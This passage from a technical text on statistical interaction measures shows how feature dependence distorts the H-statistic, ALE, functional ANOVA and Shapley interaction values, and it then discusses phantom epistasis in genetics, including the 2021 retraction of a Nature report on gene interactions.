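The model $x^2$ scores zero on both measures. At a correlation of 0.99, ALE therefore gives nearly the same result for two models that make nearly the same predictions, whereas $H^2$ does not. This also means ALE can miss a genuine interaction. If the process contains $xz$, ALE attributes nearly all of it to a pair of curves.

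Grömping regards this as a flaw. Her simulations use the model

$$f(x_1,x_2)=200+x_1-0.5x_2+0.1x_1x_2,$$

where the effect of $x_2$ is a straight line for any fixed $x_1$. The partial dependence on $x_2$ is also a straight line, with a slope of 0.5 whatever the correlation. The ALE main effect, however, is $2.3x_2-0.018x_2^2$ at a correlation of −0.9 and $-1.3x_2+0.018x_2^2$ at 0.9, apart from a constant. Both curves contain part of the interaction. Apley and a later co-author, Zhu, reply that one should not expect an interaction with a correlated feature to stay out of the main effect.

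Both sides have a point, because they expect different things from a main effect. Grömping knows the formula and wants the plot to recover its terms, which partial dependence does well if the model is accurate everywhere. An analyst with a random forest usually can't be sure of that, and then how partial dependence separates the curve from the interaction depends on predictions that nobody can check. Of Grömping's forests, the one that extrapolated worst gave an almost flat partial dependence curve, although the true effect rises. Its ALE curve rose at roughly the right rate in the middle of the range and fell slightly towards the ends. Grömping still does not trust ALE to estimate something reasonable in every case.

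She suggests dividing the cases into groups by the value of one feature and drawing a partial dependence curve for the other feature in each group, only over the range that occurs in that group. This avoids the most distant inputs and still shows an interaction as a difference between curves. In the same forest, the curves rose in three of the four groups and fell slightly in the group with the lowest $x_1$. The true slope in that group averages about 0.25, so the grouped curves still exaggerated the interaction.

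ALE also depends on the size of its steps. If an interval is wider than the spread of the nearby data, moving a case to the end of the interval can take it outside the support. When $z$ copies $x$ exactly, every step leaves the support, because changing one feature while holding the other fixed makes them unequal. ALE then gives different results for the two trees that agree at every data point, just as $H^2$ does.

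### Detecting interactions from local effects

*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the same small steps to detect interactions. In the model $x_1^3+x_2+0.5x_1x_2$, for example, the response to a small change in $x_1$ is $3x_1^2+0.5x_2$. Among cases with the same $x_1$, this response varies only with $x_2$, which reveals the interaction. SAILS divides the range of $x_1$ into intervals and, within each, fits smooth curves that predict the response from the other features. It reports an interaction with a feature if that feature's curves differ significantly from a flat line in an approximate test.

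Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS in 30 simulated samples of 1,000 observations. The outcome depended on interactions between $x_1$ and five other features, three of which had correlations with $x_1$ of about 0.3, 0.55 and 0.85. SAILS reliably detected these interactions despite the correlations. It also correctly detected no interaction for a noise feature whose correlation with $x_1$ was about 0.85.

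These results come from applying SAILS to the true function, which is correct at every input. The noise feature does not appear in that function, so its $H^2$ with $x_1$ would also be zero. The experiment therefore shows that correlation does not distort the curves SAILS produces, but it does not test how well SAILS works on a fitted model that extrapolates badly.

SAILS is also meant to identify the form of an interaction, and correlation affects this more. One of its measures tests whether an interaction is a product of two separate functions by comparing the curves from different intervals at a shared reference value. For the feature with a correlation of 0.85, no value occurred in every interval, so the program could not compute the measure. Its plots likewise leave out combinations without data. In an application to electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, the curves for strong sunlight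 cover only the daytime hours. A partial dependence plot would also include predictions for strong sunlight at midnight.

### When the interaction is really in the model

In defense of the H-statistic, $xz$ really is an interaction, so a score of 1 describes the model correctly. This matters if someone applies the model to inputs unlike its training data. Suppose a farmer uses the potato model to decide whether to triple the water without adding soil. A model that adds the two amounts would predict a larger potato, while Kronseder's would predict none. An auditor needs to know about this difference even if no farm in the data has such a combination.

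But $H^2$ is crude even for that purpose, because it weights the mixed inputs as if the features were independent, and the inputs the model receives in use may have quite different frequencies. An auditor learns more by choosing the expected combinations and computing differences of differences for them directly. Kronseder's model predicts 2 for one unit each of soil and water, 6 for three units of each, and 0 if only one of the two amounts is raised from 1 to 3. The difference of differences is $6-0-0+2=8$, which measures how far the model departs from additivity for that change.

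The reply does not help someone who wants to learn about the regression function or the process. When the choice between $x^2$ and $xz$ depends on the learning algorithm rather than the data, so does the score. Potatoes may well die with too much water, as Kronseder's model predicts, but she wrote that rule into the model by hand, and none of the farms in the data could have provided evidence for it.

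## How dependence changes what counts as an interaction

The H-statistic and accumulated local effects give different results for the model $xz$ because they subtract different main effects from the same joint effect. The interaction is whatever remains, so its size depends on how the analyst defines a main effect. A standard definition works well when the features are independent, but when they are dependent it can produce an interaction for a model that only adds the features up. The definitions that avoid this problem have other drawbacks.

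### Functional ANOVA with independent features

Functional ANOVA, named after the statistical analysis of variance, splits a function into a constant, a main effect for each feature and an interaction for each group of features. For two features,

$$f(x_1,x_2)=f_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+f_{12}(x_1,x_2).$$

Effects can move between these parts without changing any prediction, so the split needs a rule. With independent features the usual rule is

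$$f_0=E[f],\quad f_1=E[f\mid x_1]-f_0,\quad f_2=E[f\mid x_2]-f_0,\quad f_{12}=f-f_0-f_1-f_2,$$

where $E[f\mid x_1]$ is the average prediction for cases with a given value of $x_1$.

Enouen and Liu (2022) work through the function $1+x_1+x_1x_2$, with independent features that are uniform between −1 and 1, in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*. Averaging over $x_2$ removes the product, so the constant is 1, the main effect of $x_1$ is $x_1$, the main effect of $x_2$ is zero, and the interaction is $x_1x_2$. These components are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two of them averages to zero. Their variances therefore add up to the variance of the function, $1/3+1/9=4/9$, and the interaction accounts for a quarter of it. These shares are called Sobol indices.

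A function of ten features has 1,024 components, as *Functional Decomposition*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, points out. Analysts therefore usually stop at pairs.

When the features are independent, cases with a given $x_1$ have the same distribution of $x_2$ values as all other cases. When they are dependent, the analyst has to choose between two averages. Independent averaging combines the given $x_1$ with the $x_2$ values of all cases, as partial dependence does. Conditional averaging uses only the cases that have that $x_1$.

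### A sum that acquires an interaction term

Conditional averaging avoids the unrealistic inputs of the previous section, but it has a surprising effect on additive models. Let $f=x_1+x_2$, where both features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$. Cases with a given $x_1$ have an average $x_2$ of $rx_1$, so the main effects are $(1+r)x_1$ and $(1+r)x_2$. That leaves

$$f_{12}=x_1+x_2-(1+r)x_1-(1+r)x_2=-r(x_1+x_2).$$

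At a correlation of 0.9 and $x_1=x_2=1$, each main effect is 1.9. They sum to 3.8, but the prediction is 2, so the interaction term is −1.8. Each main effect includes part of the other feature's contribution, and the interaction term corrects this double counting. The term is a sum of separate functions of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so its difference of differences is always zero, and it is not an interaction in the sense of a departure from additivity.

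The variances of the terms also no longer sum to the variance of the function. In this example, the function has a variance of 3.8, each main effect 3.61 and the interaction term 3.08. Dividing the interaction term's variance by the total gives the interaction a share of 81%. Subtracting the main effects' variances from the total and dividing what remains by the total gives −90%. For independent features, the two calculations always agree. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011) warn in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* that the usual indices can lead to wrong interpretations when inputs are dependent.

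Conditional averaging can also reverse the sign of an interaction that is in the model. Enouen and Liu give the example of $x_1x_2$ when the two features are identical and uniform between −1 and 1. Knowing either feature then determines the prediction, so the averages are $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. The mean prediction is 1/3, which gives

$$f_{12}=x_1x_2-x_1^2-x_2^2+\tfrac13.$$

Wherever $x_1=x_2$, this equals $-(x_1x_2-\tfrac13)$, the negative of the centred product. The same thing happens to every function of two identical features, because each main effect equals the whole centred function and the interaction term has to subtract one of them. The term therefore cannot be used to tell whether the model contains $x_1x_2$, $x_1^2$ or $x_1+x_2$.

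The reversal also occurs when the features are correlated but not identical. For standard normal features with correlation $r$ and the model $x_1x_2$, the interaction term is $x_1x_2-r(x_1^2+x_2^2)+r$. Its covariance with the product $x_1x_2$ is $1-3r^2$, which is negative once $r$ exceeds about 0.58.

### Shapley interaction values

The choice of average also affects Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory and divide a payoff among players. In machine learning the features are the players. The payoff $v(S)$ of a group $S$ is the average prediction when an analyst knows only the features in that group. With two features, the Shapley interaction value is

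$$v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing).$$

With more features, the calculation averages such differences over groups of the other features. If the analyst replaces unknown features independently of the known ones, an additive model gets an interaction value of zero for every pair. If the analyst instead averages over the unknown features conditional on the known ones, the value for two features is the same $f_{12}$ as before, so the model $x_1+x_2$ gets an interaction value of $-r(x_1+x_2)$.

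A feature can have a nonzero interaction value even if the model ignores it. Suppose the model is just $x_1$. Knowing $x_2$ alone still helps to guess the prediction, because the average $x_1$ for a given $x_2$ is $rx_2$. The interaction value is therefore $x_1-x_1-rx_2+0=-rx_2$. An auditor who read this value as a property of the model would wrongly conclude that the model uses $x_2$.

Redundancy, meaning information that both features carry, can also hide a real interaction. In the model $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$ with a feature correlation of 0.5, the prediction at $x_1=x_2=1$ is 4, the average prediction given either feature alone is 2.5, and the overall average is 1. The conditional interaction value is $4-2.5-2.5+1=0$, because the redundancy cancels the contribution of the product term.

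Single-feature scores may not reveal this interaction. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, describe how splitting each component of a decomposition equally among its features gives Shapley values. For the sum $x_1+x_2$ at $x_1=x_2=1$ and a correlation of 0.9, each feature gets its main effect of 1.9 plus half of the −1.8 interaction. Each score is therefore 1, the same as with independent averaging. If $x_2$ is 0 instead, the scores are 1.45 and −0.45, whereas independent averaging gives 1 and 0.

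Independent averaging suits questions about the model because it assigns zero to features the model ignores and to pairs of features the model does not combine. A bank auditing its scoring program needs both properties. However, the result may depend on the model's predictions for inputs that never occur.

Conditional averaging suits questions about how much information a feature adds. A doctor who has read one thermometer may want to know how much a second reading would change the expected risk. The negative term from redundancy is then part of the answer, since the second reading mostly repeats the first. Conditional averaging gives identical results for any two models that agree on the support of the data distribution. As Oh puts it, conditional replacement preserves the joint distribution but changes the question. The method requires estimating, for every group of features, how the unknown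 features vary given the known ones.

Oh's own interaction measure may allow a compromise. It replaces the explained case's values for two features with those of a background case, first one at a time and then together, and computes the difference of differences in the model's output. Because all the replacement values come from the same background case, the result is zero for any pair that the model does not combine. This holds even when the background cases come only from the neighbourhood of the explained case, which keeps the inputs fairly realistic. But a narrow neighbourhood also shrinks the measured size of real interactions. For the model $xz$, the result is the gap between the two cases in $x$ times their gap in $z$.

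### Fitting the main effects together

The false interaction in $x_1+x_2$ appears because the analyst calculates each main effect separately, as if the other did not exist. Hooker proposed fitting all the components together in *Generalized Functional ANOVA Diagnostics for High-Dimensional Functions of Dependent Variables* (2007). He was concerned that common diagnostics put too much emphasis on what a function does in regions of very low probability. His components minimise

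$$\int\Big(\sum_S g_S(x_S)-f(x)\Big)^2 w(x)\,dx,$$

where $S$ runs over all groups of features and the weight $w$ can be the density of the data. Each component must also satisfy a condition called hierarchical orthogonality, which makes it uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features. For a pair, this means that

$$E[f_{12}\mid x_1]=0\quad\text{and}\quad E[f_{12}\mid x_2]=0.$$

When either feature is fixed at any value, the interaction averages to zero over realistic values of the other. The main effects of a two-feature model then add up to its best additive approximation. An additive model is its own best additive approximation, so $x_1+x_2$ has main effects $x_1$ and $x_2$ and no interaction.

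The table compares the three definitions for normal features with a correlation of 0.9. It gives the interaction term at $x=z=2$.

| Model | Independent averaging | Conditional averaging | Hierarchical orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x+z$ | 0 | −3.60 | 0 |
| $x^2$ | 0 | −2.43 | 0 |
| $xz$ | 4 | −2.30 | 0.12 |

Hooker's hierarchical orthogonality conditions give the two additive models no interaction and the product model $xz$ very little, because the sum of a parabola in $x$ and a parabola in $z$ can reproduce most of the product on these data. Accumulated local effects are computed differently but give a similar result. In the model $xz$, they give $x$ a main effect of $0.45x^2$, compared with $0.50x^2$ under Hooker's conditions, ignoring constants.

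Molnar's *Functional Decomposition* warns that Hooker's components can entangle the effects of correlated features. This cannot happen in an additive model with a unique decomposition, because the model's original functions, once centred, already satisfy Hooker's conditions. Entanglement arises only when the model contains an interaction, and part of that interaction then moves into the main effects.

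Hierarchical orthogonality is weaker than ordinary orthogonality. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) explains that the components still average zero but are no longer all orthogonal to each other. For example, two main effects may be correlated, and so may two interactions that share only one feature.

Chastaing and colleagues therefore add covariances to the variance shares. The share of $x_1$ is the variance of its main effect plus that effect's covariance with every component that does not contain $x_1$, divided by the total variance. The shares always add up to 1, but individual shares can be negative. For $x_1+0.2x_2$ with a correlation of −0.9, they are 1.21 and −0.21. The second share is negative because $0.2x_2$ partly cancels $x_1$, which makes the predictions vary less.

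### Moving effects out of the interaction

Lengerich and colleagues apply Hooker's idea to tree-based models, whose predictions form a table with one cell for each combination of feature ranges. They define a pure interaction as variance in the outcome that no smaller set of features can describe. To find it, their algorithm subtracts the weighted average of each row of the interaction table from that row and adds it to the main effect. It then does the same with the columns and repeats both steps, without changing the model's predictions, until every row and column averages zero.

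The house-price example with an interaction from the beginning, here with prices in thousands, illustrates this. Suppose 45% of houses are small and badly located, 45% are big and well located, 5% are small and well located, and 5% are big and badly located.

| | Bad, small | Bad, big | Good, small | Good, big |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 150 | 250 | 200 | 400 |
| After subtracting row averages | −10 | 90 | −180 | 20 |
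| After subtracting column averages | 17 | 63 | −153 | −7 |
| Pure interaction | 5 | −45 | −45 | 5 |
| Pure interaction if all four are equally common | 25 | −25 | −25 | 25 |

The difference of differences is 100 in every row, because moving a row or column average does not affect it. However, the interaction spreads differently over the four kinds of house. When size and location are dependent, most of it falls on the combinations that rarely occur.

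The algorithm can converge slowly when features are strongly dependent. In this example, the averages still to be moved shrink by only a fifth with each pass over the rows or columns. This contradicts a theorem stated by Lengerich and colleagues, which implies that the remaining amount at least halves per pass on average. The algorithm still reaches the right answer. In their tests, it moved almost everything in the first pass, but those tests used uniform or random weights, which do not imitate strongly correlated features.

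Lengerich and colleagues compared three sets of weights. Uniform weights treat all cells as equally common, which brings back the problem of unrealistic inputs, since a house that nobody has seen counts as much as a typical one. Empirical weights use the frequencies in the training data, so they ignore empty cells. Laplace weights combine uniform and empirical weights. Lengerich and colleagues argue that the weights should come from the true distribution, but analysts seldom know it.

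The weights mattered in practice. In one experiment, models used criminal records from Florida to predict reoffending or imitate COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Many main effects taken directly from XGBoost had the opposite sign to those of other models. Purification made the models agree much better, but the strength of the effects still depended on the weights. Among models that predict deaths in intensive care, one fits main effects before interactions, and purification hardly changed its effect of age. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, which measures kidney function and was involved in many interactions, changed considerably, and its interpretation near a value of 50 depended on the weights.

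In a model of California house prices, the unpurified interaction between latitude and longitude indicated that the most expensive homes were in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artifact, which came from the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas. The model's predictions for points in the ocean stayed the same, because purification only changes how an analyst divides predictions among the model's terms.

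### Conditions and computing costs

Chastaing and colleagues prove that the decomposition is unique if the features are not too dependent. Their condition is that, for some fixed $M>0$ and any split of the features into two groups, every combination of values is at least $M$ times as common as it would be if the groups were independent. Correlated normal features do not meet this condition. At a correlation of 0.9, the pair $x=1$, $z=-1$ is about 0.0003 times as common as under independence, and the ratio falls towards zero for more extreme pairs of opposite sign.

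Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding black-box models with dependent inputs through a generalization of Hoeffding's decomposition*, call the assumptions behind such earlier results very limiting and replace them with two weaker ones. These exclude perfect functional dependence, such as exact copies, and degenerate statistical dependence. They measure dependence by the highest correlation that any function of one feature can have with any function of another. For two normal features, this is the absolute value of $r$, so any correlation short of perfect allows a unique decomposition.

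Il Idrissi and colleagues obtain the components by oblique projection. On a map with perpendicular axes, dropping a perpendicular from a point to an axis gives the correct coordinate. If the axes are slanted, one has to move parallel to the other axis, because perpendiculars count part of the distance twice. Conditional averaging is like dropping perpendiculars onto slanted axes, which is why it gave $x_1+x_2$ an interaction term of $-r(x_1+x_2)$.

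Even a unique decomposition can be unstable, meaning that small changes in the predictions can cause large changes in the components. For example, when $x$ and $z$ have a correlation of 0.99, the model $x-z$ has a variance of only 0.02 because its two main effects, each with a variance of 1, nearly cancel.

The components are also harder to compute when inputs are dependent. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) points out that an analyst can no longer calculate them one after another, starting with the constant and the main effects. *Functional Decomposition* describes Hooker's method as a complex system of equations that involves all the components at once. Chastaing and colleagues put off the general case and focused on inputs that form separate pairs, with dependence only within each pair.

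Ferrere and colleagues give an explicit formula for continuous features within fixed limits, provided that the density stays between two positive constants. They build each interaction from terms of the form

$$\frac{\phi_m(x_1)\,\phi_n(x_2)}{p(x_1,x_2)},$$

where $p$ is the joint density of the two features and each $\phi$ is a polynomial that averages zero over the range of its feature. If an analyst averages such a term over the data at a given $x_1$, the density cancels and the polynomial in $x_2$ averages to zero, as hierarchical orthogonality requires. The pure interaction in the house prices has the same form. Its values are proportional to one divided by the frequency of each kind of house, with alternating signs. The method breaks down where $p$ is zero, so it does not cover a town with no small houses in good locations.

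The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of features. With five polynomials per feature, the main effects and pairwise terms of 8 features need 741 coefficients. A superconductor dataset that Ferrere and colleagues use has 81 features, which would need 81,406 coefficients, almost four times the number of rows. They kept only the main effects for that dataset.

Across six datasets and four kinds of model, Ferrere and colleagues' estimates with at most pairwise terms reproduced between 85% and 100% of the variance of the predictions. On an artificial example with known components, their method and several established ones came close to the true values. But the density in that example limits the correlation between features to one third, so it does not test strong dependence. They describe their estimator as a proof of concept and have not worked out how errors in the estimated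 density affect the components.

### Crediting shared variance to main effects

The decompositions with hierarchical orthogonality all attribute as much as possible to main effects and only the rest to the interaction. Lengerich and colleagues compare this with the "reluctance" principle in statistics, which is to choose a main effect over an interaction if both predict about equally well.

The convention removes the most misleading kind of false interaction. If a model has learned $xz$ in place of $x^2$ because $x$ and $z$ are nearly identical, the convention assigns almost all of the product to two curves, one for each feature. An analyst would then correctly conclude that fitting the data hardly requires an interaction.

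The interaction term shrinks just as much when the function really is a product. The area of a rectangular plot of land is its length times its width, whatever plots a town contains. If the town's plots are nearly square, length and width are strongly correlated, and the decomposition attributes almost all of the variation in area to separate effects of the two. This describes well how area varies among the town's plots, but it is a poor way to predict what happens if someone doubles a plot's length without changing its width.

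For two features with two values each, the size of the reduction has a simple formula. If $D$ is the difference of differences and $w_1,\dots,w_4$ are the frequencies of the four combinations, the pure interaction has variance

$$\frac{D^2}{1/w_1+1/w_2+1/w_3+1/w_4}.$$

In the town where size and location usually go together, this gives a standard deviation of 15,000, and the interaction accounts for 1.6% of the variance in prices. In a town where all four kinds of house were equally common, the standard deviation would be 25,000 and the share 7.1%. Each kind of house has the same price in both towns, so the difference of differences is 100,000 in both. An analyst who compares variance shares between two populations may therefore report a change in an interaction when only the mix of cases has changed.

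The same sum of inverse frequencies determines how precisely the data can measure the interaction. With independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $n$ sales, the estimate of $D$ has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\frac1{w_1}+\frac1{w_2}+\frac1{w_3}+\frac1{w_4}\right).$$

The sum is 16 when all combinations are equally frequent and 44 in the town with dependent features, so estimating $D$ there with the same precision takes 2.8 times as many sales. A small pure interaction can therefore mean either that $D$ is small or that the informative combinations are rare. Reporting $D$ with its margin of error distinguishes these cases, but the variance share alone does not.

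This also affects the results of Ferrere and colleagues. For a neural network trained on California house prices, main effects alone accounted for 88% of the variance in the predictions. Part of that 88% may come from the convention, and the network may be much less additive for houses unlike those in the data.

The convention also doesn't help us choose between interactions of the same order. Suppose the outcome is $xw$, where $w$ is independent of $x$ and of a near-copy $z$, and all three have mean zero. If a fitted model learns $(xw+zw)/2$, both products already satisfy hierarchical orthogonality, since each averages zero at every value of either of its features. Purification therefore leaves them unchanged, and the false interaction between $z$ and $w$ looks as strong as the real one. In Gao and Sun's experiment, XGBoost learned proxy pairs of this kind, in which a noisy copy replaced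 one of the interacting features.

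## Interactions produced by an unmeasured cause

Most of the false interactions described so far would disappear if the analyst knew the regression function exactly, but one produced by an unmeasured cause can remain. Two features that are imperfect proxies for the cause can interact in the regression function even though neither affects the outcome in the generating process.

### Two noisy measurements of one trait

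The clinic with two thermometers is an example of this. Let $t$ be the gap between a patient's true temperature and normal, scaled so that it is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the risk be $t^2$. The readings are $x=t+e_1$ and $z=t+e_2$, where the two errors are independent and normal with variance 1. Among patients with a given pair of readings, $t$ has mean $(x+z)/3$ and variance $1/3$. The average of a square is the squared mean plus the variance, so the regression function is

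$$E[t^2\mid x,z]=\frac{(x+z)^2}{9}+\frac13=\frac{x^2}{9}+\frac{z^2}{9}+\frac{2}{9}\,xz+\frac13.$$

The product $xz$ has a coefficient of 2/9 even though the equation includes both squares. Raising $x$ from 0 to 2 adds 0.44 to the expected risk when $z$ is 0 and 1.33 when $z$ is 2. The increase is larger when $z$ is 2 because a single high reading may well be an error, and a second high reading makes that less likely.

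Improving both thermometers equally makes the spurious interaction larger. If both errors have variance $s^2$, the product coefficient is $2/(2+s^2)^2$, which rises towards one half as the errors shrink. Making only one thermometer nearly perfect reduces the interaction. With error variances of 0.01 and 1, the coefficient is only 0.02, because $x^2$ alone then describes the risk almost completely.

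In this example the interaction depends on the curved effect of temperature. If the risk were $t$ itself, the regression function would be $(x+z)/3$, which is additive. A cause that is either present or absent can make its proxies interact without a curved effect. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that each of two tests is positive for 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, with independent errors. The probability of disease is 0.5% after two negative results, 16% after one positive and one negative, and 88% after two positives. The second positive result therefore raises the probability far more than the first, although neither test affects anyone's health.

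### Two markers and a hidden variant

Geneticists call an interaction between genetic variants epistasis. They often look for it using markers, which are recorded positions in the genome where people differ. The variant that affects the trait may not be among the markers.

Suppose that markers $A$ and $B$ are independent and that each is present on half of all chromosomes. An unmeasured variant occurs on half of the chromosomes that carry both markers and on no others. The outcome is 1 if the variant is present and 0 otherwise, so the average outcome is 1/2 for chromosomes that carry both markers and 0 for all others.

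| | $B$ absent | $B$ present |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ absent | 0 | 0 |
| $A$ present | 0 | 0.5 |

The regression function is $0.5\,AB$, and its difference of differences is 0.5. This interaction comes from dependence between the markers and the variant. The two markers are uncorrelated, so an analyst who checks only for dependence between them would miss the problem.

Such a pattern can arise naturally when a mutation first occurs on a chromosome that already carries $A$ and $B$. That chromosome's descendants inherit all three together until recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, separates them. Ignatieva and Ferreira (2025), in *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies*, give a table of eight chromosomes in which the mutation occurs on every chromosome with both markers and on no others. The mutation is then identical to the product $AB$, so no regression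 can separate their effects. A mutation confined to any of the other three combinations has a similar effect. For example, one that occurs exactly where $A$ is present and $B$ is absent equals $A-AB$, so the markers have an interaction of −1.

### A retracted report of gene interactions

In February 2014, a team led by Gibran Hemani and Joseph Powell reported in *Nature* that many pairs of common variants interact to influence gene activity in human blood. *Phantom epistasis between unlinked loci* (Hemani, Powell and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team tested every pair of 528,509 markers, about 140 billion pairs, against the activity of each of 7,339 genes in 846 people. They found 501 interactions that passed a very strict significance threshold. In two further datasets with 2,131 people in total, 30 of these were significant again after correction for 501 tests.

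Later in 2014, Wood and colleagues published a reply, *Another explanation for apparent epistasis*. They had whole-genome sequences for 450 people, which included many variants that the original markers missed. They replicated many of the interactions, but in each case a single third variant could explain all the apparent epistasis. As in the example above, the pair of markers stood in for one variant with an additive effect.

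Hemani and his co-authors, in *Response to: An alternative explanation for apparent epistasis* (2014), objected that 19 of the 30 interactions had not replicated in the 450 people at a corrected significance level. These 19 included all the interactions between markers on different chromosomes, so they thought the data were insufficient to draw conclusions about such interactions. The objection mattered because most of the 501 original interactions linked a marker near the affected gene to a marker on another chromosome. A hidden variant near the gene would normally be independent of the distant marker, so the two markers could not jointly identify it.

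The 2021 article offers a different explanation for these distant pairs. If a marker captures only part of a nearby variant's large effect, the rest stays in the residuals. Their distribution then differs from the one the standard test assumes, which can make the test statistic systematically too large or too small.

An unmeasured cause can produce a false interaction simply by making the noise unequal. Suppose that 10% of chromosomes carry the nearby marker, and that the hidden variant makes the residual variance twice as large among them as among the rest. A test that assumes equal noise then underestimates the variance of the interaction coefficient by a factor of about 1.7. At a threshold as strict as the one in the 2014 report, this would make false positives more than a million times as frequent as intended. Such an interaction is in neither the regression function nor the process that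 generated the data, so it is an error of the test. Only the pairs of neighbouring markers fit Wood and colleagues' explanation.

The new explanation does not fully account for the distant pairs either. When Hemani and colleagues simulated it, false interactions appeared but seldom replicated at the corrected threshold. Their signs agreed between samples no more often than expected by chance, whereas the signs in the original report had agreed. The 2021 article shows that the test was unreliable, but it does not fully explain why some of the distant interactions replicated in new data.

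*Nature* retracted the original report on 11 August 2021. According to the *Retraction Note* (Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues, 2021), all 14 authors accept the revised interpretation, and all but Greg Gibson agree with the retraction. Retraction Watch's *Authors — except one — retract 2014 Nature paper on genetics* (2021) reports that Gibson considered the retraction unnecessary and thought it could discourage scientists from correcting themselves. Powell told Retraction Watch that the team first submitted a short note about the test in October 2015 and continued the work until 2020. By the time of the retraction, other papers had cited the original report 114 times and Wood and colleagues' reply 63 times.

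Some reported interactions remain significant after researchers account for sequenced variants. *Genetic interactions affecting human gene expression identified by variance association mapping* (2014) retested 131 replicated interactions by adding each sequenced variant that affected the relevant gene to the model, one at a time, and 57 remained significant. These are better candidates for real epistasis, but adding variants one at a time cannot rule out that two variants together explain an interaction.

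### When phantom epistasis can occur

The name for this artifact, phantom epistasis, comes from de los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019), in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)*. Linkage disequilibrium is the geneticists' term for statistical dependence between variants. They consider one unmeasured variant $q$ with an additive effect $b$, and two markers $x_1$ and $x_2$ with no effect, all centred to mean zero. In a very large sample, the regression of the outcome on the markers and their product has the coefficients

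$$\begin{pmatrix}\beta_1\\ \beta_2\\ \beta_{12}\end{pmatrix}=T^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}E[q\,x_1]\\ E[q\,x_2]\\ E[q\,x_1x_2]\end{pmatrix}b,$$

where the matrix $T$ contains the variances and covariances of the two markers and their product. If the markers are independent of each other, this simplifies to

$$\beta_{12}=\frac{E[q\,x_1x_2]}{E[x_1^2x_2^2]}\,b.$$

In the example with $A$ and $B$, the numerator is 1/32, the denominator is 1/16 and $b$ is 1, which again gives 0.5.

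De los Campos and colleagues derive three necessary conditions for a false interaction. First, the variant must depend on at least one of the markers. Second, a weighted sum of the markers must not determine the variant completely, because the markers' main effects would then capture its whole effect and leave nothing for the product. Third, the variant and both markers must be jointly dependent, because the product coefficient is zero if one marker is independent of the pair formed by the variant and the other marker. An analyst who has not measured the variant cannot check these conditions and can only see how the two markers depend on each other.

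One study estimated how often an unmeasured cause produces a false interaction by simulating traits using real genotypes from UK Biobank, a large British health study. In the simulations, a variant on chromosome 1 had an additive effect that explained 0.5% or 1% of the variation in the trait. The study then tested for an interaction between a marker adjacent to the variant and a second marker at varying distances on the other side of the variant. The adjacent marker captured about 8.5% of the variant's variance on average, and the two markers immediately around the variant captured 15%. Because the simulated effect was additive, a sound test at the 5% significance level should report an interaction in 5% of cases. With 250,000 people and a variant that explained 1% of the variation, the rate was as high as 28% for some pairs.

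Some researchers try to avoid false interactions by testing only pairs of markers with a squared correlation below 0.1. In these simulations, false interactions were most common when the squared correlation was between 0.1 and 0.2, but they were also frequent between 0.05 and 0.1. The rate was close to 5% when the squared correlation was below 0.01, which in these data usually meant that the markers were at least 1.5 to 2 million letters of DNA apart. Even a limit of 0.01 does not rule out false interactions, since $A$ and $B$ in the example have a correlation of exactly zero. The limit works in human data because uncorrelated markers are usually far apart, and a hidden variant is then unlikely to depend on both.

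With 10,000 people, the rates were only slightly above 5%. Larger samples make the problem worse, as they do when an analyst leaves out a curve. A variant with a larger effect also makes the false interaction easier to detect, and in the same study, a variant that explained 50% of the variation produced still higher rates.

When the second marker was on a different chromosome, the rate stayed close to 5%. This agrees with the third condition and does not contradict the 2021 explanation of the distant pairs, which requires a variant with a large effect.

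In small samples of inbred plants, distant markers can also jointly represent a hidden variant. Zan, Forsberg and Carlborg (2018), in *On the Relationship Between High-Order Linkage Disequilibrium and Epistasis*, searched the genomes of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in genetics research, for variants that a pair of markers identifies better than either marker alone. They found strong joint dependence even between chromosomes. In a sample of 100 plants, a fifth of the variants in one region had a squared correlation above 0.65 with some combination of two markers, at least one of which was more than a million DNA letters away. Such variants were less common in the full sample of 728 plants. Chance probably explains part of the difference, because a search through millions of pairs will find some that happen to match a variant in a few plants. A larger sample reduces these coincidences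 but does not remove a dependence that exists in the whole population.

### Better predictions from a false interaction

Breeders use genetic markers to predict traits such as yield, and models with interactions between markers have sometimes predicted better than additive ones. In *Phantom Epistasis in Genomic Selection*, Schrauf, Martini and colleagues (2020) tested whether this advantage depends on the number of markers. They predicted flowering time in 1,035 *Arabidopsis* lines and seed weight in 2,018 rice varieties, using between 100 and a million markers. They also simulated purely additive traits, placing the causal variants midway between markers and leaving them out of the models.

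The table shows the gain in accuracy from using one interaction model, a Gaussian kernel, instead of the additive model. The kernel model predicts similar values for plants with similar markers and can represent interactions among any number of markers. Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and observed values in plants not used to train the model.

| Markers | *Arabidopsis*, real trait | *Arabidopsis*, simulated additive traits | Rice, real trait | Rice, simulated additive traits |
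|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.066 | +0.061 | +0.099 | +0.034 |
| 1,000 | +0.027 | +0.040 | +0.050 | +0.013 |
| 10,000 | −0.004 | +0.004 | +0.015 | −0.009 |
| 100,000 | −0.019 | −0.009 | +0.010 | −0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.019 | −0.011 | +0.008 | −0.013 |

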